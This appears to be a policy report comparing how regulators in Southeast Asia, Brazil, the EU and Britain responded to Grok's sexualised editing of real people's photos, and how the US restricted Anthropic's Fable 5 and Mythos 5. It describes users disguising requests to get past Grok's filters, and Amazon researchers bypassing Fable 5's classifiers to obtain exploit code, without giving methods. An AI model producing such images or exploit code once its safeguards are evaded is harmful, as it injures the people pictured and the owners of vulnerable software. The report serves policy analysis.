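Indonesia's ministry called the conditional return a proportionate, "measured" form of law enforcement and said it remained open to dialogue. In the Philippines, Aguda said the government also wanted to support responsible innovation because new technologies contribute to national development. Trajano broadly approves of the blocks, but another reason he gives for caution about long ones is that a ban in one country can push harmful content into less regulated places or teach users to get around restrictions.

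These arguments have some merit. Most people who lost access to Grok had presumably never used it to undress anyone in images, yet they could no longer ask it ordinary questions either. The governments could also restore the block easily. Philippine telecoms companies had cut Grok off within a day, so if officials had found the promises to be false, they could have had it blocked again just as quickly, which makes a mistaken reinstatement less serious.

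But this depends on someone looking for failures and acting on them. Neither Malaysia's commission nor the Philippine cybercrime centre responded when Reuters asked about its results. None of the three governments is reported to have published findings from a later check or to have blocked Grok again. Digital Policy Alert's *Department of Information and Communications Technology lifted access restriction* (2026) records the Philippine investigation as concluded on the day Grok returned. The database's Malaysian timeline, in *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026), ends when the block was lifted. It is unclear whether the Malaysian commission ever filed the lawsuit it had announced.

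The governments could also have asked for a staged return, with the chatbot restored at once and the editing of photos of people switched off until government staff had tested it. Adila Alfa Krisnadhi, who heads an AI degree programme at the University of Indonesia, told Kompas during the block that xAI could certainly build technical limits of this kind, but doubted that it wanted to. The Philippines seems to have come closest to a staged return, if xAI did promise to remove image manipulation there. An official could have checked whether it had by trying to edit a photograph on a phone.

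## Grok in Brazil, Britain and the European Union: orders and investigations without a block

Brazil, Britain and the European Union responded to the same image editing without blocking Grok. Brazil's authorities tested Grok themselves, rejected X's account of its fixes and, on 11 February 2026, gave X five working days to prove that the fixes worked. The European Commission and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations in January, and neither had reached a decision by early December. There is no report that any of these authorities made Grok stop editing photos in the meantime.

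### Brazil's own tests

Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, treated the edited pictures as a misuse of personal data. In a technical note of 20 January, ANPD (2026) reasoned that an artificial picture of an identifiable person is that person's data, so a company that generates one needs a legal basis. The agency reasoned that X had none, because people do not post ordinary photos for others to turn into sexual ones. This reasoning also applies to people who have never used X, since anyone can upload a picture of them.

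The agency also cited X's own rules, which already banned sexual images made without consent, including pictures that put one person's face on another's naked body. X's users could therefore reasonably expect it not to offer a tool for making such images. The agency refused to put all the blame on the people who typed the requests, since the harmful picture exists only because the model processes the photo, and X had deliberately built the model into its platform.

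Between 9 and 16 January, agency staff tested free versions of Grok on the web, using photos of a colleague and no pictures of children. When they asked for a nude image of a particular person without supplying a photo, Grok produced one but blurred it, blocked the download and refused to remove the blur. When they uploaded a real photo, Grok changed the person's clothes and put them in an intimate, sexualised scene. If staff had tested only text requests, they might have concluded that the safeguards worked.

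The note does not give the number of attempts or failures. Staff finished testing four days before the date when X later said its main fix was in place, so the tests are good evidence about mid-January but little use for judging that fix.

The agency concluded that the failures were structural. In an earlier inquiry into Grok's training, X had told the agency that its safety team rated the risks minimal, but the safeguards it described covered only text. The note proposed acting jointly with other authorities or, if that was impossible, ordering X to prevent such images in every version of Grok. It did not propose switching off photo editing in the meantime.

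### X's answer and the February order

On the same day, the ANPD, federal prosecutors and the justice ministry's consumer secretariat jointly recommended that X stop Grok from generating sexualised images without consent and set up procedures for finding and removing them.

Before the recommendation, X's Brazilian subsidiary had claimed in a letter that Grok's public account was a user account like any other. In a further letter on 27 January, it said that xAI ran the account and that the subsidiary had no technical or legal means of intervening in the platform. Dias (2026) reports in *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes* that Brazilian courts have long rejected this kind of argument. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended X nationwide and made Starlink, another of Elon Musk's businesses, pay X's fines.

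X also reported that on 20 January it had blocked all users worldwide from generating non-consensual images of real people, and that it had removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. It admitted that some users disguised their requests as harmless ones and that its systems had difficulty distinguishing levels of clothing.

These claims were weak. If the figure of 5,300 posts is worldwide, it equals less than 0.2 percent of the 3 million sexualised images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated, although some of those images may have been lawful. A week after the supposed worldwide block, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain still got sexualised images from two-thirds of their requests.

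The three authorities rejected X's answer on 11 February. X had sent no technical reports, no concrete evidence that its measures worked and no means of monitoring them. The prosecutors added that much of what X had sent was generic or did not concern that year's Grok incident. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026), preliminary tests by the authorities' own technical teams indicated that Grok was still producing sexualised content involving children and adults who had not consented.

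The ANPD and the consumer secretariat therefore ordered X to prevent such content immediately, in all versions of Grok, and to document within five working days that its corrections were effective. The prosecutors required monthly reports on the posts X removed and the accounts it suspended. The authorities threatened daily fines and court action if X did not comply.

Indonesia had accepted a letter from X ten days earlier, whereas Brazil asked for proof of what X's letters claimed. But the order apparently did not define proof. It set no maximum failure rate and named no outside tester. The monthly figures measure X's response after harm has occurred, and a rise in removals could mean either better detection or more abuse. The authorities would learn more by sending Grok the same set of photo requests every month and counting how many it fulfills. Their staff had already run a similar test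 in January.

It is unclear whether X met the five-day deadline. Digital Policy Alert's timeline of the case ends with the February order, and there is no report that the authorities imposed the daily fines. Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026) reported on 27 November that the ANPD, the justice ministry and the federal police were checking platforms' safeguards against AI images of child sexual abuse.

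### Brazil's 2024 order against Meta

The ANPD had taken a stronger measure on 2 July 2024, when it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts to train its AI and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed. The agency objected that Meta had informed people poorly, made it hard for them to refuse and included children's data without adequate protection.

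The agency lifted the order on 30 August, after Meta submitted a compliance plan. Meta agreed to notify users by email and in its apps, and to provide a simpler opt-out form that people without an account could also use. The agency kept the ban in place for under-18s' data until it reached a final decision.

Meta's plan was only a promise, but outsiders could check much of it. A user in São Paulo would know whether the email had arrived and could try the form, but could not see whether Meta then left their posts out of its training data. Italy had the same difficulty with OpenAI's objection form.

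The fine is unlikely to have worried Meta. If the company had ignored the order for all 59 days, it would have owed about 3 million reais, a little over half a million dollars. The halt probably mattered more, because Meta could not lawfully train on the posts until it had satisfied the agency. In the Grok case, the agency threatened X with fines but did not suspend the feature, so X could delay complying without losing the use of it.

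By August 2026 the ANPD had gone on to suspend a single feature, live streams on the chat service Discord, according to *Novo 'xerife' das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026). The agency could presumably have considered a similar step for Grok's photo editing, which X can restrict separately from the rest of the chatbot.

### The EU's unused interim measures

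Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises the largest platforms, including X. Article 70 of the Act, reprinted by Prighter, lets the Commission order interim measures once it has opened proceedings that could end in a finding of non-compliance. The case must be urgent because the service's users are at risk of serious damage, and the Commission must have made a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach on a first examination. The measures last for a specified period, which the Commission can renew.

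The Act's *Recital 142* explains that the power exists to prevent developments that a final decision could hardly reverse. Sexualised pictures fit this description well, since a ruling a year later cannot delete the copies that strangers have saved. However, Article 70 refers only to damage to users, and a woman whose colleague uploads her photo may not use X. Brazil's data protection law covers her directly. Article 70's limit to users would probably not have prevented the Commission from acting on Grok, because many of the people in the pictures had posted the originals on X themselves.

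On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year. The order preserved evidence but did not restrict the feature. X announced its broader curbs the following week, but a Commission official told reporters that the curbs had not convinced the Commission, according to BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*.

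The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January to examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X also had to send the Commission a risk report before introducing any Grok function that would critically change those risks. In the full announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, the Commission warned of interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". The warning gave X a reason to make changes, but the Commission did not define a meaningful adjustment or set a deadline for one.

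A prima facie finding should not have been very difficult, because the Commission can read X's risk reports and see what is missing. Suzanne Vergnolle, who has studied them, found that none of the three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a system related to it, so X should have covered them all in its reports. X might answer, as it did in Brazil, that another company runs Grok.

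Urgency was probably the harder condition to meet. By late January X had restricted Grok's public account, which had produced most of the public images, so the Commission would have had to show that the remaining versions still threatened serious damage. It could have tried to show this with a week of tests like the ANPD's.

When the Commission opened the proceedings, national regulators lost their powers under the Act to pursue the same suspected breaches. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which normally oversees X because the company has its European base there, can assist the Commission but cannot use the Act to intervene sooner.

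Blocking X altogether is a more distant possibility. Under Article 82 (*Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts*), the Commission must exhaust every other way of ending a breach that is still causing serious harm before it can ask the Irish regulator to assess whether restricting access is necessary and proportionate.

As of 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the proceedings began, Vergnolle still described their outcome as open. There is no report that the Commission imposed interim measures on X over Grok. It imposed interim measures on Meta over WhatsApp under competition law, a power it has used sparingly, according to Houthoff's *A rare show of force*.

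A settlement over Grok might include terms like those in a separate case against X. In July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct other breaches of the Digital Services Act. X has six months to carry it out, and an independent auditor will check the measures, according to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). That audit would be better verification than any authority has obtained for Grok's image editing. But the investigation behind the plan began in 2023, so the case is a poor model for stopping harm quickly.

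### Ofcom's investigation in Britain

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened an investigation on 12 January. Ofcom must gather evidence, issue a provisional notice if it finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, and let X respond before it decides. It can then order X to make specific fixes and impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

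Ofcom needs court orders, known as "business disruption measures", to cut off a service or its income. None of these orders switches off just one feature. Ofcom (2026) explained when it opened the case that they are for the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and that the court must find them appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain.

The Act also allows interim versions of these orders, but they save less time than the name suggests. Ofcom must show that the provider is probably breaking its duties and that the danger is too serious to wait for the end of the investigation. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in October that proving a probable breach takes about as much evidence as obtaining a full order. The breach must also be ongoing. Griffiths (2026), in *Online Safety Act*, pointed out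 that a site can escape an order by blocking British users or going offline, even though it could easily return. X's curbs in mid-January may similarly have made an order harder to obtain, since Ofcom would have needed evidence about what Grok still did afterwards.

Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and the matter is urgent. He also raised the idea of letting Ofcom order a provider to act in urgent cases without going to court first. With that power, Ofcom might have ordered X in January to switch off the editing of real people's photos. Griffiths said the power would need appropriate limits and safeguards. These would matter because Ofcom could burden a company before proving that it had broken the law.

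Another gap in British law is that the Act generally leaves out images that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the internet. It covers what users share with each other and what search services find. If a chatbot's images are pornographic, the Act requires only that the service keep children away from them. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app and website, where X's January curbs had been weakest. On 6 February it became a crime to create such images or ask for them, but that law applies to the person making the request.

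On 17 February, Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, in which its researchers would test them using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The audit would provide the right kind of evidence, but Ofcom's latest update on the case, from 14 October, includes no results from it.

That update, in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), narrowed the case to X's handling of illegal content and users' complaints. Ofcom had found that accounts without a confirmed adult age could reach pornography on X under certain conditions. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it, so Ofcom stopped investigating X's compliance with the duties that protect children from legal but harmful material. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the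 investigation. After nine months, Ofcom had issued no provisional notice about Grok.

### Whether to fix the feature or block the service

The Brazilian consumer group Idec asked prosecutors in early January to investigate Grok and suspend it. When the authorities issued a recommendation instead, Idec compared it to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire" and said that the violations would continue without a suspension or other precautionary measure. Its point is partly about who suffers from delay. A provider loses money each day it fails to repair a suspended feature, but if the feature stays on, the delay harms the people in the photographs instead, and the provider has less reason to hurry.

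Events in Brazil supported Idec's position. When the authorities tested Grok again 22 days after their recommendation, it still failed. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating publicly. Some of those pictures may predate the restrictions, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh test.

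The first argument for fixing the feature while the service stays available is that a block also affects people who use Grok or X for other things. Ofcom said that blocking a site would be a significant step because of its effect on freedom of expression. This objection is strongest against blocking X, where millions of people read news and argue about politics, and weaker against blocking only Grok. The three Southeast Asian governments blocked only Grok, but their blocks did not cover its public account on X. Brazil's order applied to every version of Grok and left ordinary conversations alone, so on paper it was both more complete and narrower than those blocks.

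Idec's alternative also looks less protective given what happened in Indonesia, where the block lasted 22 days as well and ended without a test. The block gave Indonesians some protection during those weeks, when people in Brazil had almost none, but afterwards Brazil, unlike Indonesia, was still demanding evidence.

Both arguments are compatible with suspending photo editing alone. People could have kept asking Grok ordinary questions, and X would have borne the burden of delay. X's admission that it struggled to distinguish levels of clothing strengthens the case for such a suspension, because refusing every edit to a photo of a person does not require judging clothing. Until X produced its evidence, people would have lost harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from the background of a family picture.

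## The American order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whereas Brazil's authorities gave X five working days to prove that its fixes to Grok worked. When Anthropic kept the models running, the Commerce Department barred it from giving any foreigner access without a licence, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The department allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June.

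### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company therefore gave it only to selected members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use such models to find weaknesses before attackers do and repair them.

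Fable 5 was for the general public. Its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that detect and block harmful requests or outputs. When a classifier blocked a request, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answered instead.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past these safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Amazon informed Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated subject, and they urged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives this account. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to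 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 pm call that set the 90-minute deadline and gave no details beyond a "national security threat". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a source close to the company denying that it had refused to fix anything. Anthropic evidently declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but it may still have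 been willing to fix the flaw.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried in NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Foreign persons include people who live in the United States without permanent residence, and some of Anthropic's staff were in this group.

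American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic disabled them for all its customers to be sure of complying, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 pm, everyone had lost access. Anthropic explained in its 30 June post that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Italy's 2023 orders against Replika and ChatGPT also led to shutdowns that went beyond what they formally covered.

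The order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and only a few users, so Amazon's bypass does not explain its inclusion. Officials were separately worried about who those users were. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting that Herrera and Nolan cite. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so Amazon's call may have settled an argument already under way.

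### The powers behind the letter

American export controls cover technology and software as well as physical goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the Commerce Department to impose these controls, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security applies them through the Export Administration Regulations.

An "is informed" letter is a private notice from the bureau telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chip equipment to stop sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. A letter makes sense when a company is about to ship chips to a suspicious buyer, because the chips would be gone long before the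 department could finish writing a public rule.

Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 act, lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, "such as by informing a person that a license is required", according to the official text on GovInfo. An export-control expert told Reuters, in a report Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the department had never used this power before.

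However, the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a process described earlier in the same section. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the president leads this process with the commerce, defence, energy and state departments, and the public must have a chance to comment. The department has not said whether or when this process identified Anthropic's models.

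The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an export will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The bureau introduced the rule in 2021 to carry out an instruction from Congress to control dealings with foreign military intelligence services, as its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* (2021) explains.

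Military intelligence officers in Moscow or Beijing would surely want a model that finds unknown weaknesses in software, and Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the public record supports this kind of concern. But the letter required a licence for every foreigner in the world, including a pharmacist in Toronto, and the lawyers could find no precedent for using these grounds so broadly. The department might reply that a ban limited to a few countries would protect very little, because a Russian officer can easily open an account that appears to belong to someone in Toronto. Anthropic's inability to check nationality supports that reply, although the argument does not appear in the letter.

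### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Both provisions cover only exports and similar transfers. When the pharmacist asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on the provider's computers and only the text of the answer is sent to Canada. Lawyers doubt that this counts as exporting the model.

Under the regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". This rule plainly could apply to a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks a control on weights is the easiest kind to defend. But it would affect only foreign employees who work with the weights directly, since ordinary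 users never receive them.

The bureau's past positions count against applying the letter to ordinary use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control if the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

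The department could argue that access lets a foreign laboratory copy the model by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, which a computer produces from the source code and which people cannot easily read. A skilled engineer can do this with a lot of work, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner object code as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat access to a chatbot more strictly because someone might reconstruct part of the model from its answers. This reading of the rules is persuasive, but distillation is still a danger, and Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, distil its models.

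Another argument for the department is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, which could include instructions for building a tool for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein points out that this would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on every answer makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

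Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter. After it was published, Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate, because the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

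### How dangerous the bypass was

The officials' case began with Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company had withheld an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. Fable 5 had the same kind of ability, so protecting the public depended on how well its safeguards worked. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 might pose a national security risk so large that a government could be expected to intervene over any other technology that posed it.

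Officials believed this had happened. Sacks said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that officials thought it gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking ability. According to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site, a senior White House official said the NSA had verified Amazon's findings. If so, the agency may have confirmed only that the bypass worked, not that it produced anything dangerous.

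Anthropic replied that the bypass had revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. When it gave the same material to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. The Kimi result is especially relevant to an order about foreign military intelligence, because Chinese officers would have little need for an American model if a Chinese one could do the same work.

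Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending a system ask every day. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, but she was one of the few people outside the dispute who had read it. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter that called the threat overstated and asked the government to lift the restrictions. Many of them probably had not seen the report. They also had an interest in the outcome, because security teams use these models.

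Anthropic's tests covered what the bypass had already produced, but officials were worried about what it might produce next. A method that gets Fable 5 to perform an easy forbidden task might also work on a hard one, and testing weaker models on the easy task would not reveal this. Anthropic could have used Amazon's method to give Fable 5 tasks that Mythos 5 completes and Opus 4.8 fails, then counted how many it completed. The company says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published such a test, and the government has published no evidence at all.

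Based on public information, Anthropic has the better argument about this particular bypass, but the officials' first reaction was not unreasonable. They had Amazon's warning and calls from several other companies, and Anthropic itself had described the model's abilities as dangerous. A halt of two or three days to run the tests would have been fairly easy to defend, but Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks.

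Some observers suspected another motive. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right. An official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out for a technical reason: no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. Both explanations could be true, and the public evidence cannot show how much each contributed.

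### A voluntary scheme and a compulsory licence

On 2 June, a week before Fable 5's release, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release. Officials would also help choose "trusted partners" for early access. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by two lawyers, but ten days after the signing Anthropic needed a licence.

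The two measures do not strictly conflict. The executive order created no licensing requirement, but it left in place the powers Congress gave the Commerce Department in 2018. But the letter changed what "voluntary" meant for developers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's pathway.

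OpenAI's next release shows the effect. On 26 June, at the government's request, the company limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved, although no licence was required. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic says it had already done much of what the scheme envisaged. It had worked with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios on 13 June that the government had not objected to the release. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that Anthropic claimed to have received explicit approval. The second claim is stronger, and officials have not publicly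 confirmed it. If it is true, a developer could cooperate before a release, obtain approval and still lose its product three days later.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the identification process for emerging technologies, what evidence supported the military-intelligence risk, and whether other models had the same ability. They also asked what criteria would end the licence requirement and who would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published any.

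Kessler addressed some of these points at the July hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He said that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. The state, defence and energy departments review applications for export licences, but the bureau does not need their approval to send an "is informed" letter. This account of how the bureau handles such letters is reasonable, but it does not answer the House members' question about section 4817, which was whether the government had identified the models as an emerging technology before controlling them.

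A committee member asked Kessler about the report that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler said, adding that the bureau had acted on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and is also part of the Commerce Department. He did not make clear whether CAISI had examined Amazon's bypass before the letter went out or only during the negotiations that followed.

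Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government in a federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The company, an American legal technology firm with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the government had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", which another statute protects from some government restrictions.

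No ruling has been reported in Legion's lawsuit. The department withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, which restored Legion's access and probably removed most of the reason for a judge to decide the case. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's label in court, but it negotiated over the export controls. No court is known to have decided whether using a model from abroad counts as an export, and the department could rely on the same theory again.

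### How the models came back

The June letter explained how to apply for a licence but apparently not what would persuade the department to end the requirement. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts believe no developer can meet that condition, because every current model can be jailbroken in some way. Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily, but by 16 June the talks had stalled.

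Lutnick first eased the order on 26 June, when he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place but kept the right to change the list at any time. The list contained more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

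The models returned in stages, starting with Mythos 5, the more dangerous version. This order makes more sense under export control, where the department's main concern is who receives the technology, than as a response to weak safeguards, since Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials could check 100 named institutions, but they could not check the millions of people who might sign up for Fable 5.

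*Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) noted that nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had done to earn the concession. The article's sources said that Amodei had stepped back and left another co-founder, Tom Brown, to deal with Lutnick, which reduced the friction. Personal relations, as well as the quality of the safeguards, may have affected how long the suspension lasted.

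On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that in the few remaining ones the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the figure as 99.9 percent, which Anthropic's post does not support.)

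A persistent attacker could still get past a 99 percent block rate. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic might notice the repeated attempts, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The figure also covers only one known technique, so it does not measure how Fable 5 would respond to a method that Amazon's researchers had not thought of.

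The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful for some ordinary work. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a margin of safety around the dangerous ones. In its view, Amazon's technique had entered this margin without reaching anything harmful. Blocking the technique meant blocking more harmless requests too. Anthropic warned that this would affect routine coding and debugging but did not say how often. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 refused too much of their defensive work.

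When the new classifier blocks a programmer's harmless request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If those tests were right, the classifier withholds very little from attackers, who can get the same help from weaker models, while programmers lose access to the better model for some of their work. The change would then have done more to settle the dispute than to improve safety.

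### Who checked the repair

According to Anthropic, researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". So a government body with technical expertise apparently examined the repair before the public got Fable 5 back. This was a considerable improvement on the checks in Indonesia, which had accepted a letter from X, and in Italy, which had let ChatGPT reopen based on OpenAI's own report.

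CAISI's view is known only through Anthropic. Spencer Fane's lawyers repeat it, but they drew on the company's announcement. Lutnick's public statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, mentioned an evaluation by the Bureau of Industry and Security and joint work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but gave no test results. According to the Center for AI Safety, administration officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models, which may explain why CAISI has not published its view.

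Anthropic's sentence appears to mean that CAISI considered the old safeguards extraordinarily strong too. This also creates a difficulty for the government, because those safeguards were in use on 12 June, when the department decided that the models were too risky for any foreigner to use. CAISI may have judged the safeguards strong overall while still wanting the one gap closed, but outsiders cannot tell without its report.

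### The commitments and the threat of a second order

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic:

- to look for security risks in its models and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models;
- to inform the government of malicious activity.

Frenkel and Swanson also reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. California's DMV had required Cruise to correct particular faults before it could return, whereas Anthropic's commitments mostly concern what it does after the requirement is lifted, including with models it has not yet built.

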